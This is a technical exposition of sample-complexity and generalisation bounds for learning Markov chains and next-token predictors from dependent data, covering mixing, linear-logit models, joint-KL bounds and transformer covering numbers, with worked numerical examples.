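Generalisation bounds have to hold for every model in a class at once, so a variance calculation for one quantity isn't enough. The older of the two standard tools is blocking, developed by Bin Yu in 1994. It divides the sequence into 2μ blocks of m tokens and keeps every other block. The kept blocks are m tokens apart, so for large m they are nearly independent. The proof replaces them with exactly independent blocks, which adds about (μ − 1)β(m) to the probability that the bound fails. Here β(m) is the total variation distance between the joint distribution of the past and the future from m steps on, and the distribution they would have if they were independent. The theory for independent data then applies, with μ examples in place of n. The same argument covers the blocks left out.

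McDonald and colleagues restate a bound that Mohri and Rostamizadeh proved in this way. If every loss lies between 0 and L, then with probability at least 1 − η the expected loss exceeds the training loss by at most a complexity term for μ examples plus

L √[log(2/η′)/(2μ)], with η′ = η − 2(μ − 1)β(m).

The theorem requires η > 4(μ − 1)β(m). In the example, β(m) = ½ × 0.98ᵐ, and for 95% confidence this allows at most 15 blocks of 333 tokens each. The term above is then 0.37L, compared with 0.014L for 10,000 independent tokens. The blocks have to be several relaxation times long because the small dependence between neighbouring blocks adds up over all of them. Half of the tokens also fall in the gaps between blocks. For log loss, L is finite only if the model gives every token at least some fixed positive probability.

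Concentration inequalities avoid some of this waste. They bound the probability that a function of the whole sequence is far from its mean. Suppose that changing token t alone changes the function by at most cₜ. For independent tokens, McDiarmid's inequality bounds the probability of a deviation of s or more by 2 exp(−2s²/Σcₜ²). Paulin proves the same bound for Markov chains, except that Σcₜ² is multiplied by a factor of at most nine times the mixing time.

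The proof uses a coupling that Katalin Marton devised. Two copies of the chain agree up to some position, differ there, and then evolve together so that they soon coincide again. Changing one token therefore affects roughly τ later tokens, where τ is the mixing time. Applying this token by token gives n terms of size (τc)², which sum to nτ²c². Paulin first groups the tokens into n/τ blocks, each of which can change the function by τc, so the sum is (n/τ)(τc)² = nτc².

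| Calculation for the example | Independent draws that 10,000 tokens are worth |
|---|---|
| Variance of the share of a, for a long sequence | 101 |
| Paulin's bound on that variance, using the spectral gap | 100 |
| Paulin's version of McDiarmid's inequality | 32 |
| Blocking, at 95% confidence | 15 |

The variance bound is almost exact here, but it applies only to sums over single tokens. Paulin also derives Bernstein inequalities for these sums, which use the variance to show that large deviations are exponentially unlikely. The proof published in 2015 was incomplete for general state spaces, but the correction does not change the statement for finite chains.

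All of these bounds replace n with something like n/τ, where τ is the mixing time. An error that would be of order √(1/n) for independent tokens becomes of order √(τ/n).

### The same tokens as data about transitions

Now suppose we want to estimate the transition probabilities instead. Each token occurs about 5,000 times, give or take 500, and each occurrence is followed by an independent random choice between staying and switching. The standard error of a row's estimated switching probability is √(0.01 × 0.99/5,000) = 0.0014. The expected KL error is about 1/(2 × 5,000) = 0.0001 nats, while the entropy of the source is 0.056 nats. The learned table's expected loss is therefore within 0.2% of the lowest possible, although the same data leave the share of token a uncertain by five percentage points.

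The uncertainty about the share hardly affects prediction. If one token had 3,000 visits, four standard deviations below the average, the error in its row would still be only 0.00017 nats.

A construction by Patrick Billingsley shows why this works. Each token has an endless list of independent draws from its row of the transition matrix, and the chain moves by taking the next unused draw from the current token's list. The result has exactly the distribution of the original chain, so the transitions out of a token can be treated as the first entries of a list of independent draws. The number of entries used depends on their values, which is the difficulty described in the opening section, but a proof can handle this by bounding the error for every plausible number of visits. Mixing is then needed only to show that each token gets enough visits.

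Wolfer and Kontorovich (2018), in *Statistical Estimation of Ergodic Markov Chain Kernel over Discrete State Space*, use this construction to find how long a sequence must be to estimate the whole matrix. Their error measure adds up the absolute errors in each row and takes the worst row. Up to constants and logarithms, an error below ε requires no more than

max{V/(ε²π_min), 1/(γ_ps π_min)}

tokens. Their lower bound is max{V/(ε²π_min), (V log V)/γ_ps}, again up to a constant, which matches when all tokens are equally frequent. The mixing term does not grow as ε shrinks. It is a fixed burn-in, the number of tokens the chain needs before it has visited every token often enough. In the example, with constants and logarithms ignored, it is the larger term only for ε above 0.28.

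For the frequencies of pairs of tokens, the same work gives an upper bound on the sample size of about V² times the mixing time, divided by ε², so mixing multiplies the main term. Pair frequencies depend on the stationary distribution as well as the transition probabilities. The two-token example confirms that slow mixing makes the stationary distribution harder to estimate, since 10,000 tokens give only as much information about the share as 101 independent draws, and reweighting the rows cannot change this.

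Estimating every row of the transition matrix still takes far more data than predicting the next token. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the rarest of which has frequency 10⁻⁹, the first term of the bound is 5 × 10¹⁵ tokens at ε = 0.1. A prediction risk of V²/n = 0.1 nats requires 2.5 × 10¹⁰ tokens. The two errors are on different scales, but most of the difference comes from π_min, because estimating the full matrix requires learning even the rarest token's row accurately.

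A bound that contains γ_ps is useful in practice only if γ_ps is known. Wolfer and Kontorovich (2022), in *Improved Estimation of Relaxation Time in Non-reversible Markov Chains*, show that about 1/(γ_ps π_min) tokens from a single sequence are necessary and sufficient, up to logarithmic factors, to estimate γ_ps within a constant factor. Karagulyan, Kasprzak and Alquier (2026), in *Minimax estimation of the pseudo-spectral gap of continuous Markov chains*, extend the method to continuous states and combine it with Paulin's Bernstein inequality to get error bounds that can be computed from the data alone. This would be hard for text, because the states are contexts of k tokens and the rarest may never occur in the training data.

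### Prediction when the gap is known

In *Optimal prediction of Markov chains with and without spectral gap*, Han, Jana and Wu restrict the minimax prediction risk to reversible chains whose spectral gap is at least γ₀. For two tokens they find the exact rate:

Risk(2, n; γ₀) ≍ (1/n) max{1, log log min(n, 1/γ₀)}.

For n = 10,000, the factor after 1/n is 1.36 at γ₀ = 0.02 and 2.22 with no restriction on the gap. The relaxation time can therefore grow from 50 steps to more than the length of the sequence while the formula's value rises by a factor of only 1.6. The best predictor again treats sequences with a single switch separately. After a final run of r equal tokens, it assigns probability 1/(r log(1/γ₀)) to a switch, so it requires the value of γ₀.

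For larger vocabularies, only sufficient conditions are known. Han, Jana and Wu prove that the ordinary add-one estimator, applied to the whole sequence, attains the parametric rate V²/n if the gap γ₀ is at least of order (log V/V)^¼. If V is at least of order (log n)⁶, a gap of order (log(n + V))²/V is enough. Han and Wu later relaxed the vocabulary condition to V at least of order log n log log n, with a gap of order (log n)²/V.

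The improvement matters at realistic sizes. With V = 50,000, n = 10¹¹ and the unknown constants set to one, the first condition requires a gap of at least 0.12. The second does not apply, because V is far below (log n)⁶, which is about 2.6 × 10⁸. The newest condition requires only that V exceed 82 and the gap be at least 0.013.

A rough calculation shows why larger vocabularies tolerate slower chains. The number of visits to token i is reliably close to nπ(i) once nπ(i) is well above (log n)/γ₀. For rarer tokens the count may be far below nπ(i), but the add-one estimator never gives a successor probability less than 1/(n + V), so its error is at most about log n when n is larger than V. The sequence ends in such a token with probability π(i), which is below (log n)/(γ₀n), so the token adds at most (log n)²/(γ₀n) to the risk. The total over V tokens is at most V(log n)²/(γ₀n), and this bound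 is no more than V²/n exactly when γ₀ is at least (log n)²/V.

For a fixed vocabulary, the parametric rate holds for the whole class if and only if the gap is bounded away from zero. The compression argument of the previous section can't prove any of these improved rates. As Han and Wu point out, the redundancy stays at order V² log(n/V²) even when the gap is large, because it includes the large errors at small sample sizes.

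### When the mixing penalty is real

Many published bounds contain a factor of the mixing time in their main term, and researchers have asked whether the problem requires this factor or only the proof does. In the two-token chain, either can be true on the same data, depending on the model. A model that ignores the context and learns a single probability for a does best by assigning one half. Trained on 10,000 tokens from the slow chain, it misses that value by about 0.05, which raises its loss by 0.005 nats. With independent tokens, the increase would be 0.00005 nats. The first-order table has two parameters instead of one, yet its estimation error is only 0.0001 nats.

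The difference comes from the errors of the best model in each class. The error at each step is 1 if the next token is a and 0 otherwise, minus the predicted probability of a. For the correct table, this error has mean zero given everything before it, so errors are uncorrelated at all distances, however slowly the chain mixes. The context-free model's errors are positive throughout a run of a's and negative throughout a run of b's, so they average out only as fast as the runs do.

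*Learning with little mixing* (Ziemann and Tu, 2022) turns this into a general theorem for squared loss. The learner observes Yₜ = f*(Xₜ) + Wₜ, where the noise Wₜ has mean zero given the past, and picks f̂, the function with the smallest squared training error in a class that contains f*. Next-token prediction fits this form if Yₜ is a vector with a one for the next token and zeros elsewhere, and f*(Xₜ) is the row of true next-token probabilities.

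Let g = f̂ − f*. Because f̂ fits the training data at least as well as f*,

Σₜ ‖g(Xₜ)‖² ≤ 2 Σₜ ⟨Wₜ, g(Xₜ)⟩.

The left side is the in-sample error, and the noise on the right adds up as it would for independent data. The size of the class determines how well some g can match the noise by chance, and the mixing time does not appear. To extend the bound to fresh sequences, the proof has to show that the average of ‖g‖² over the training contexts is not far below its expected value. It doesn't matter if the average is too high. Earlier proofs controlled deviations in both directions, which brought the mixing time into the main term.

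The one-sided step needs a condition called hypercontractivity: the average of ‖g‖⁴ must be at most a constant C times the square of the average of ‖g‖². This excludes errors that are large in a few rare contexts and zero elsewhere, which the training sequence could easily miss. Under this condition, for a bounded class, mixing appears only in a term of the form

(size of a finite approximation to the class) × exp(−n/(8C‖Γ‖²)),

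where Γ is a matrix that records how strongly each part of the sequence affects later parts. Once n is large enough for this term to vanish, the error has the same order as with n independent examples. For classes described by a few parameters, ‖Γ‖² may even grow almost as fast as n, so the chain can mix much more slowly than exponentially. If the class is merely bounded, without the stronger condition, the analysis does not remove the penalty.

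Every finite chain that visits all its tokens and does not cycle satisfies the condition with C = 1/π_min, but the resulting burn-in can be very long. In the example, C = 2 and ‖Γ‖² is about 9,900, so the exponential begins to shrink only at around 160,000 tokens, although the direct calculation above showed that 10,000 are enough. For a full table over a vocabulary of V = 50,000 tokens, C is at least 50,000 and the logarithm of the class's size is of order V², so the guarantee starts near 10¹⁵ tokens. The theorem shows that the penalty eventually disappears, but it can greatly overestimate how many tokens that takes.

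The transition is easier to see in a simulation. Ziemann and Tu generated sequences of 25-dimensional vectors, where each vector was a fixed nonlinear function of the previous one, plus noise. They compared a model trained on one sequence with a model trained on independent points that had the same distribution at each time step. The ratio of the two models' errors approached one as the data grew, but this took more data for the system that mixed more slowly.

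Ziemann and Tu report a lower bound by Nagaraj and colleagues showing that, in linear regression where no function in the class is correct, losing a factor of the mixing time is unavoidable in the worst case. This is consistent with the results in which mixing affects only the burn-in, because those apply when the class contains the correct function.

The favourable result may not carry over to language models, for two reasons. First, squared error, unlike log loss, hardly penalises giving a rare token probability zero. For log loss, the worst-case logarithm from the lazy-state chains remains. Second, the assumption that the class contains the truth is doubtful for text, because a model with a finite window misses whatever depends on tokens before the window. Its errors are then likely to stay correlated through a passage or a whole document, as the context-free model's errors do through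 a run. For the part of the loss due to misspecification, the older, more pessimistic count is probably more accurate.

### Many independent sequences

Restarting the chain limits the effect of slow mixing, because correlations can't extend beyond one sequence. The table shows the example's 10,000 tokens split into independent sequences, each started from the stationary distribution, and uses the exact variance for the given sequence length.

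| Sequences × length | Worth for the share of a, in independent draws | KL error of the first-order table, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10,000 | 101.5 | 0.00010 |
| 10 × 1,000 | 106 | 0.00010 |
| 100 × 100 | 177 | 0.00010 |
| 1,000 × 10 | 1,068 | 0.00011 |

Splitting the data improves the estimate of the share only when the sequences are not much longer than the relaxation time of 50 steps. It makes the estimated table of transition probabilities slightly worse, since the first token of each sequence has no predecessor.

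For slower chains, using many independent sequences shortens the burn-in. The number of times token i occurs in one sequence lies between 0 and T and has mean Tπ(i). The N counts are independent, so by a standard Chernoff bound on their sum, the probability that token i occurs less than half as often as expected is at most exp(−Nπ(i)/8). This bound doesn't depend on the mixing time or T. With a billion sequences, even a token of frequency 10⁻⁶ is practically certain to occur at least half as often as expected, even if the chain doesn't mix within a sequence. The argument assumes that every sequence comes from the same chain and starts from its stationary distribution, which is a poor description of documents on different subjects by different authors.

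## Learning an order-k chain within a restricted class of models

A model with shared weights can need far fewer tokens than a count table if the source has the structure the model assumes. Yüksel and Flammarion analyse this case for order-k chains. Their learner minimises the training loss over a class of bounded, Lipschitz logit functions, whose values stay within fixed limits and cannot change too abruptly. They find that the in-sample error falls at the optimal rate in the number of tokens, while the out-of-sample error has an additional term that depends on how the chain mixes. Both rates depend on the statistical complexity of the class, so the error need not grow exponentially with k.

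### Linear logits

In a linear-logit model, each earlier token adds its own contribution to the logit of the next token. If c₁ is the latest token, c₂ the one before it, and so on, the logit of token x is

b(x) + A₁(x, c₁) + A₂(x, c₂) + … + Aₖ(x, cₖ).

Each Aⱼ is a V × V matrix, so the model has about kV² parameters. A few are redundant because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The model has exactly (V − 1)(k(V − 1) + 1) free parameters, or 49,104 for V = 100 and k = 5. The table compares this model with others for the same V and k.

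| Model | Parameters, approximately | What it assumes about the context |
|---|---|---|
| Count table | 10¹² | nothing |
| Linear logits plus a term for each pair of positions | 10⁷ | tokens interact at most in pairs |
| Linear logits | 5 × 10⁴ | tokens contribute separately |
| First-order table | 10⁴ | only the latest token matters |

The drawback is that the true chain must have this form, or nearly so. In a linear-logit model, the word "not" two places back changes the log-odds of "but" against "and" by the same amount whether the latest word is "only" or "yet", whereas in English the change depends on the latest word.

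A small example shows how much loss this can add. Suppose a second-order chain on two tokens produces b with probability 0.9 if the last two tokens differ, and with probability 0.1 if they are the same. All four contexts are equally frequent. Knowing only one of the two previous tokens doesn't help, since b still follows half the time. The best linear-logit model therefore gives each token probability one half and has a loss of 0.693 nats. The entropy of the source is 0.325 nats, so 0.368 nats of avoidable loss remain however much data the learner has. A count table can learn this chain by estimating only four probabilities.

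### Why the in-sample error needs no mixing

A short argument for a finite class shows why dependence between tokens does no harm at the training contexts. It applies to single tokens a method that Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, use for whole sequences. The argument measures error by the squared Hellinger distance between two next-token distributions,

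D²(P, Q) = Σₓ (√P(x) − √Q(x))² = 2 − 2 Σₓ √(P(x)Q(x)),

which lies between 0 and 2.

Let F be a class of |F| models that contains the truth P, and let cₜ now stand for the whole context of token Xₜ. For any model Q in F, consider the ratio

√(Q(Xₜ|cₜ)/P(Xₜ|cₜ)) / (1 − ½D²(cₜ)),

where D²(cₜ) is the squared distance between P and Q in that context. Given everything before Xₜ, the numerator has mean Σₓ √(P(x|cₜ)Q(x|cₜ)), which equals the denominator. The ratio therefore has mean one at every step, whatever the past was, and so does the product of the ratios over all n tokens. By Markov's inequality, the product exceeds |F|/δ with probability at most δ/|F|. With probability at least 1 − δ, it stays below |F|/δ for all models in the class at once.

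Now let Q̂ be the model with the lowest training loss. It fits the training tokens at least as well as P does, so the numerators in its product multiply to at least one. The product of the factors 1/(1 − ½D²(cₜ)) is then at most |F|/δ. Taking logarithms, and using −log(1 − u) ≥ u, gives

(1/n) Σₜ D²(cₜ) ≤ 2 log(|F|/δ)/n.

This argument does not require the chain to mix, be stationary or even have finite order. The tokens may come from one long sequence or many short ones.

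To turn the result into a KL error, we need a limit on how far Q can fall below P. If all logits lie between −B and B, the ratio P/Q is at most e⁴ᴮ for any two models in the class. A standard inequality then bounds the KL divergence by (2 + 4B)D², so the in-sample error is at most

4(1 + 2B) log(|F|/δ)/n.

Linear-logit models form an infinite class, but a fine grid of weights can approximate it. A Lipschitz condition ensures that a small change in the weights changes the logits only slightly. For V = 100, k = 5, B = 10 and n = 10⁹, a grid that moves no logit by more than 1/n has about 10¹¹ values for each of the 49,104 weights. The logarithm of the number of models is then about 1.25 million, and the bound on the in-sample error is about 0.1 nats. The usual large-sample approximation, half the number of parameters divided by n, is 0.000025 nats, so the bound is loose by a factor of about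 4,000. Even so, it requires only a billion tokens, a thousandth of the number of entries in the count table.

### From training contexts to fresh ones

For out-of-sample error, the training contexts must also be representative of those in a fresh sequence. Shared weights make this easier. With V = 100 and k = 5, a count table needs data on 10¹⁰ contexts, whereas a linear-logit model needs data on each of 100 tokens at each of five positions. It can then predict in contexts that never occurred in training. But if a token is missing from the training data, the data don't determine the weights in its columns of the matrices Aⱼ. The out-of-sample bound needs a further term because, when a chain mixes slowly, a token can be absent from one whole sequence and common in the next.

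Fast mixing is sufficient to rule this out, but it isn't necessary. Suppose that every token has an upper-case and a lower-case form, and that a sequence almost never changes case. The chain mixes extremely slowly because the case of the first token persists. But if the models in the class treat the two forms alike, a lower-case sequence is as informative about upper-case text as about lower-case text, so the slow part of the chain has no effect on the error. Yüksel and Flammarion base their bounds on a condition they call rephrasability, which Yüksel describes as "a looser version of mixing". They also discuss whether rates that don't depend on mixing at all are possible.

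Such rates do exist for linear systems, in which each observation is a vector of real numbers. Even, Yüksel and Flammarion (2024), in *Long-Context Linear System Identification*, study sequences in which each vector is a linear function of the previous k vectors plus independent noise. With m coordinates per vector there are km² unknown coefficients. A least-squares estimator, restricted to coefficients below a known size, recovers them with a total squared error of

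km²/(N(T − k)),

up to constants and logarithmic factors. The error is proportional to k only because there are k matrices to estimate. If we instead treated the last k vectors as one long vector, as in the block construction for Markov chains, an unrestricted first-order model would have k²m² coefficients.

An earlier work on first-order systems, *Learning Without Mixing* (2018), argues that bounds that worsen as the mixing time grows are qualitatively wrong for linear systems. In the simplest case, each number is a times the previous one plus noise of variance one. For large n, the variance of the estimate of a is about (1 − a²)/n, so it is 50 times smaller at a = 0.99 than for independent observations. The slower-mixing system produces larger values, which make a easier to estimate despite the noise but also magnify the effect of any error in a on the prediction. These two effects cancel,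 so the excess squared error of the prediction is about 1/n for any fixed a between −1 and 1.

In the linear system, fresh noise reaches every coordinate at every step, so the data soon cover all directions. Token chains lack this property because they can stay in a lazy state. For sources without it, *Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization* (2025) presents a general method for bounding the error in a model's parameters. The method relies on independent sequences and requires neither mixing nor stationarity.

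### Tokens with probability zero

A model with bounded logits cannot give any token zero probability. Kavian and colleagues note that, under the same assumption, the log loss is never more than 2B + log V, so every token has a probability of at least e⁻²ᴮ/V. Many continuations practically never occur in a language, but a model in this class must still give each of them some probability.

The extra loss from restricting logits to between −B and B depends on B. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context that has only one possible successor, the best the model can do is give that successor a logit of B and every other token a logit of −B. For B = 5, the other tokens together receive a probability of 0.69, and the loss is 1.19 nats instead of zero. For B = 10, the loss is only 0.0001 nats. Since the in-sample bound grows only in proportion to B, it is better to choose a large B.

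Without a limit on the weights, the training loss may not have a minimum. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis) considers data in which only a few tokens ever follow each context, and gives conditions under which a linear model can approach the lowest loss any model could have on such data. Reaching that loss requires giving probability zero to every continuation missing from the training data. A softmax with finite logits cannot do this, so the loss keeps falling as the weights grow without limit. The raw estimate in the opening section did give missing continuations probability zero, which made its KL error infinite. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows with coin flips that this makes the expected KL error infinite for every sample size, because there is always a positive probability that one side never appears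 in the sample.

This learner therefore needs the limit on the logits, but other learners can do without it. In *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*, Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026) study linear logits for two tokens, where the model has k + 1 weights, and place no limit on the weights or probabilities. They show that about k/ε independent training sequences, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to predict the last token of a fresh continuation with a KL error of ε. They adapt a more robust estimation method instead of choosing the model with the lowest training loss.

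### Finding the best model in the class

The theory assumes that the learner finds the model with the lowest training loss. This is realistic for linear logits, because the loss is a convex function of the weights and gradient descent doesn't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Rohatgi and colleagues show that, with suitable limits on the weights, finding a good model takes polynomial time. A transformer's loss is not convex in its weights, so training can stop at a model far from the best one.

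An approximate minimiser of the training loss is often good enough. The in-sample proof requires only that the learned model fit the training tokens at least as well as the true model does. If its average training loss is instead higher than the true model's by η, the bound on the KL error rises by (2 + 4B)η. This holds even if the learner doesn't know the true model, and regardless of how much lower the training loss could have gone.

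A model with few parameters can still be hard to fit. In the linear systems of Even and colleagues, restricting each matrix to rank r reduces the number of coefficients from order km² to order krm, for example from 50,000 to 5,000 when m = 100, k = 5 and r = 10. The error bound shrinks in the same proportion, but the rank restriction makes the optimization problem non-convex, and no polynomial-time method is known for computing this estimator.

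For noisy parities, the gap between the data and the computation needed appears even wider. Suppose there are two tokens, a and b, and the next token depends, with some noise, on whether the number of b's at certain earlier positions is even or odd. The learner doesn't know which positions count. The last 100 positions have 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets, but the natural logarithm of this number is only about 69. By the finite-class bound, fewer than a thousand tokens should be enough to identify the right subset if the noise level is 10%. Yet cryptographers generally assume that no polynomial-time algorithm can do it. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) notes that models whose logits form a low-rank matrix can encode such parities. It gives an efficient algorithm for learning these models, but the algorithm queries an existing model for its logits instead of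 learning from text samples alone.

### From one token to a whole sequence

A language model usually produces many tokens in a row, so small errors can add up. The chain rule for KL divergence, familiar from the redundancy argument, holds because the logarithm of a sequence's probability is a sum over its tokens:

KL(P ‖ Q) for the sequence = Σₜ E[KL(P(·|X₁…Xₜ₋₁) ‖ Q(·|X₁…Xₜ₋₁))], with t running from 1 to T.

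The contexts on the right come from the true source, not the model's own output. For a stationary chain, the joint KL on the left is essentially T times the out-of-sample error per token. An error of 0.01 nats per token becomes 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, so the model gives a typical sequence about 1/22,000 of its true probability. Errors can also accumulate when predicting a single token far ahead. Doron-Arad and colleagues prove that an error of ε/r per step is enough to predict the last token of an r-step continuation with error ε, and that some classes of models need accuracy of about this order.

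Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, use the chain rule to bound the joint KL without assuming that the truth is in the class or that the source mixes. Suppose that log(P/Q) never exceeds G, for any token, context or model in the class. Bounded logits ensure this with G = 2B + log V, even if the truth lies outside the class. If the same model applies at every position, then with probability at least 1 − δ the joint KL of the model with the lowest training loss is at most

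(1 + ε) × (joint KL of the best model in the class) + ((1 + ε)²/ε) × (TG + 1) log(|F|/δ)/N,

for any ε > 0, with a constant omitted from the last term. The theorem covers independent sequences only, so N is the number of sequences and T their length.

The last term, the estimation error, grows in proportion to T, even though the model reuses the same weights at every position and longer sequences contain more training tokens. The in-sample bound derived above limits the error summed over all NT training tokens to a constant times log(|F|/δ), so the average error per sequence is at most a constant times log(|F|/δ)/N, whatever T is. The factor T comes from extending this bound to new contexts. Without mixing, a new sequence may consist entirely of contexts absent from the training data, and the error on that sequence can be as large as TG.

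For example, suppose each sequence from a four-token chain uses only a and b with probability 1 − 1/N, and only c and d otherwise. The learner knows everything except the probability p of switching between c and d. About 37% of training sets contain no sequence with c and d. In those cases, the best fixed guess for a uniform p has an expected error of 0.193 nats per token on such a sequence, as in the three-token chain with a lazy state. A new sequence uses c and d with probability 1/N, so the expected joint KL is at least about 0.37 × 0.193 × T/N, or 0.07T/N. Adding tokens to each training sequence doesn't reduce this bound.

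Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound of this form for a model with a single shared parameter, when the true source is in the model's class. For any method of choosing a model from the class, there is a source for which the joint KL is at least T/(4N) with probability at least 0.25. Xu and colleagues also prove a lower bound proportional to T, but they construct it from T separate problems, one for each position. They extend it to shared weights by allowing the true source to be outside the shared class, in which case part of the error is due to the class itself. The one-parameter result is therefore better evidence that sharing weights doesn't remove the factor T.

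Both arguments apply to learners that choose a single model from the class and keep it fixed. In the four-token example, a predictor that re-estimated p during the fresh sequence would lose about 3 nats in total over 1,000 tokens, whereas the fixed guess loses 193.

For some purposes, the joint KL gives too much weight to large errors on a few sequences. Chen and colleagues also consider the share of sequences to which the model assigns less than a small fraction of their true probability. In the four-token example, this share is at most 1/N, however long the sequences are. When they trained models on a graph reasoning task, the final KL divergence grew linearly with sequence length, but this share did not depend on length. If a user can generate many answers and keep the best, the share is more informative than the average loss.

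### When the truth is outside the class

The bound of Xu and colleagues multiplies the best model's error by 1 + ε, which doesn't depend on T, because training minimises the average of the same quantity that the joint KL measures. The log loss of a sequence is the sum of its token losses, so a model with a nearly optimal expected loss per token is also nearly optimal for the sequence.

The error itself still grows with T. In the earlier example, where the next token depends on whether the last two differ, the best linear-logit model loses 0.368 nats per token, or 368 nats over 1,000 tokens. The theorem guarantees only that the learner will not do much worse than that model.

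The ε in the bound comes from chance differences between training loss and expected loss. Their variance is proportional to the best model's error, so their size is of order √(xy), where x is that error and y is the estimation error. Since 2√(xy) ≤ εx + y/ε, we can bound them by a multiple of x plus a multiple of y. If the true source is in the class, x = 0 and the total error falls like 1/N. Otherwise, we can make ε smaller as the data grow, and the excess over the best model falls like 1/√N. Xu and colleagues show that this slower rate is sometimes unavoidable. For some sources, any learner that chooses from the class exceeds the best joint KL by at least a constant times T/√N with a fixed positive probability.

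Results are quite different for squared Hellinger distance between whole sequences. If the true distribution is in the class, Rohatgi and colleagues report an estimation error of 2 log(|F|/δ)/N, with no dependence on T and no limit on the logits. But if it is outside the class, the learner's squared distance can be of order T times that of the best model.

Suppose that model A is perfect on 99% of sequences but loses 2 nats per token on the rest, which are recognisable from their first token. Model B loses 0.01 nats per token everywhere. The average loss is 0.02 nats for A and 0.01 for B, so training on enough data selects B. Yet the total variation distance between A's sequences and the true ones is at most 0.01. For B it is above 0.9 at T = 1,000, because the small errors add up until its sequences are easy to tell from real ones. A would therefore usually be the better generator, despite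 its higher log loss.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that no training objective that adds up a loss for each token can avoid a factor of order T in this distance. A method that compares models on whole sequences reduces the factor to a constant, but it requires a search that is impractical for large classes. No efficient algorithm can bring the factor close to a constant even for linear logits, under a standard cryptographic assumption. When the vocabulary has only two tokens, a polynomial-time algorithm can reduce the factor from T to about T/K for any fixed K.

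Another disadvantage of total variation is that it cannot exceed one. Pinsker's inequality bounds it by the square root of half the joint KL, but this bound is uninformative once the joint KL reaches 2 nats, which takes only 200 tokens at 0.01 nats per token. The square root also turns a KL error of order 1/N into a total variation bound of order 1/√N.

The guarantee also depends on which distance measures the best model's error. Xu and colleagues note that a 2025 workshop paper by Yüksel and Flammarion bounds the KL error but measures the class's misfit by total variation in the worst context. A class that is badly wrong in one context then gets a poor guarantee, even if that context is rare. Averaging over contexts helps, but the bound can still be far too large. For G = 10 and a best-model error of 0.01 nats per token, converting from total variation gives a bound of about G√0.01, or 1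 nat per token, with constants set to one. The joint-KL theorem keeps this term at (1 + ε) × 0.01.

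## Bounds that depend on the transformer's architecture

For a finite class F, the in-sample bound of the previous section depends on the architecture only through log|F|. A transformer with W weights of 16 bits each has at most 2¹⁶ᵂ settings, so log|F| is at most 11.1W. For the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 117 million weights, this limit is 1.3 × 10⁹. If some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution and the logits lie between −10 and 10, the bound falls to 0.1 nats at about 10¹² tokens, or 9,300 per weight.

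This count does not depend on how the weights are arranged. Other measures of size account for depth, width, attention heads and the magnitude of the weights, and also work for real-valued weights.

### Measuring the size of a transformer class

The covering number of a class at scale ε is the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class is within ε of one of them on every input. It takes the place of |F| when the class is infinite. A grid of weights gives an upper bound. Let L be the number of layers, and suppose that each layer enlarges a change in its input by a factor of at most ρ > 1. Changing a first-layer weight by u can then change the output by about ρᴸu, so the grid spacing must be about ε/ρᴸ. If every weight lies between −b and b, the logarithm of the covering number is about

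W [L log ρ + log(2b/ε)].

The bound therefore depends on the product of the depth and the number of weights W, and depends on the magnitude of the weights only logarithmically. The width d, the number of coordinates in the vector at each position, affects the bound through W, since a standard layer has about 12d² weights. Standard designs divide the d coordinates among the attention heads, so the number of heads H doesn't affect W. But in the class that Kong and colleagues analyse, each head has its own full-size matrices, so the number of attention weights is proportional to H.

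Bounds for transformers need not depend on the input length. If every attention score changes by at most u, softmax changes each attention weight by a factor between e⁻²ᵘ and e²ᵘ. The weights still sum to one, so when u is small, the weighted average of the vectors changes only slightly, regardless of the number of positions. Kong and colleagues prove a covering bound for softmax transformers that doesn't contain the document length.

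The bound is nevertheless very large. A network with two layers, eight heads, d = 64, V = 1,000, and one hidden layer of 256 units in each feed-forward network has about 325,000 weights. If the weights are at most 1 and ε = 0.001, the formula limits the logarithm of the covering number to 7.9 × 10⁸. In practice, people store weights at finite precision, and counting the possible settings of 16-bit weights gives a limit of 3.6 × 10⁶, which is about 200 times smaller.

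Norm-based bounds limit the norm of each weight matrix instead of counting weights. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) review several in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*. A bound by Trauger and Tewari is independent of sequence length but grows exponentially with depth. An earlier bound by Edelman and colleagues depends more favourably on the norms but contains the logarithm of the sequence length.

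Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit noise. Give each of n examples a random sign sₜ, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The complexity is the expected value of

max over models of (1/n) Σₜ sₜ × (the model's loss on example t).

For independent examples, the expected generalisation gap is at most twice the Rademacher complexity, whichever model the learner picks. A finite class with losses between 0 and c has a complexity of at most c√(2 log|F|/n), and covering numbers give similar bounds for infinite classes. This 1/√n rate is slower than the 1/n rate in the previous section. *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) obtains faster rates for the excess risk using offset Rademacher complexity, a variant that subtracts a quadratic penalty. It bounds the covering numbers through the ranks and norms of the weight matrices.

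The VC dimension applies to models with yes-or-no outputs. It is the largest number m of inputs that a class of such models can label in all 2ᵐ possible ways. It can be finite even if the weights can be arbitrarily large.

### A chain on all contexts

A language model with fixed weights defines a Markov chain whose state is the current context. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) counts contexts shorter than the window as states too, which gives V + V² + … + V^ℓ states for a window of ℓ tokens. A short context grows by one token at each step until the window is full. The chain then moves among blocks of ℓ tokens, as in the opening section. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, so the chain can move from any full context to any other in ℓ steps. It therefore has a unique stationary distribution.

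Zekri and colleagues also bound how fast the chain converges. Each t-step transition probability is within (1 − 2a)^(⌊t/ℓ⌋ − 1) of its limit, where a is the smallest probability of moving between two full contexts in ℓ steps. They trained a small transformer with a context window of three tokens on 40 binary digits. How fast the resulting 14-state chain converged depended on the temperature, the number that divides the logits before softmax. The chain converged in about 300 steps at temperature 1 and in 30 at temperature 2, but had not converged after a million steps at temperature 0.2.

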